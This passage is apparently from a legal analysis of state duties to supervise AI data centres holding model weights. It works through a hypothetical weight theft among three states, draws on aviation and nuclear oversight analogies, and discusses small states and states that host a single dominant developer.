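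State A accepted a promise and waited 14 months, during which quarterly inspectors would have visited at least four times. State B's record shows prompt repairs, which also answers the complaint that its fines were too small. State B's conduct after the theft also matters. If it had hidden the theft for a month out of embarrassment, it could have breached a duty to warn other states, even though its inspections were excellent.

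Causation matters mainly for compensation. The thief used the weakness that State A had ignored, so State A's neglect is strongly linked to the theft. State A could argue that the thief would have found another way in, which is plausible for a leading intelligence service but much less so for someone who bought a password. The link to the damage at the hospitals is weaker, because the criminals' own acts come in between. State B was not neglectful, so it has no such link to the theft.

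Because State A breached its duty, State C should get a declaration against State A, but it might not get compensation for the damage to State C's hospitals. State C should get no remedy against State B, which did not breach its duty, although the same kind of attack did the same kind of damage.

Small changes to the facts could alter this result. State B's case would look much more like State A's if researchers had published the chip flaw six weeks before the theft and State B had ignored them. State A would have had a reasonable defence if the weakness had been in equipment that took 14 months to replace and its officials had made the company restrict and monitor the connection in the meantime.

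### Few inspectors, or only one developer

A small country might host a large data centre that stores AI model weights without employing anyone who could inspect it. Aviation regulators face the same shortage. According to ICAO, 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified staff, and higher pay in industry makes this harder.

A state can delegate aviation supervision to a regional body or another state, but it remains responsible and still needs people to deal with that body and process its reports. ICAO offers voluntary assessments of the regional bodies so that governments know how far to trust them. The first assessment under the revised programme was of an East African agency, in October 2024.

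A small state could supervise AI developers in a similar way, with a regional inspection team and an office of two or three people at home. Its record would be the delegation agreement, the team's reports, and proof that an official read them and ordered repairs. The company could pay for this through its licence fee. Courts allow for a state's limited means, but a government that cannot arrange this should not license the data centre to hold dangerous weights. If it did, it would resemble the sponsoring states "of convenience" that the Seabed Disputes Chamber warned about.

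Any state, rich or poor, would find it difficult to supervise a single large developer. The NRC oversees dozens of sites, so it can report two ineffective exercises without revealing which sites failed. If a state with one developer published the same figure, everyone would know whose defences had failed. The state could delay publication until the repairs had passed a retest, or pool its figures with its neighbours'.

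The developer may also be one of the country's largest taxpayers and the only local employer of people qualified to inspect it. Ministers would find it hard to suspend its licence, and inspectors might hope to work there. Reviewers from abroad are most useful here because their careers do not depend on the company. The state should also require a minister to sign a written explanation whenever the company gets extra time for a repair. France could cite the EU AI Office's supervision of Mistral as evidence, but French inspectors would have to provide any record of visits to the company's servers.
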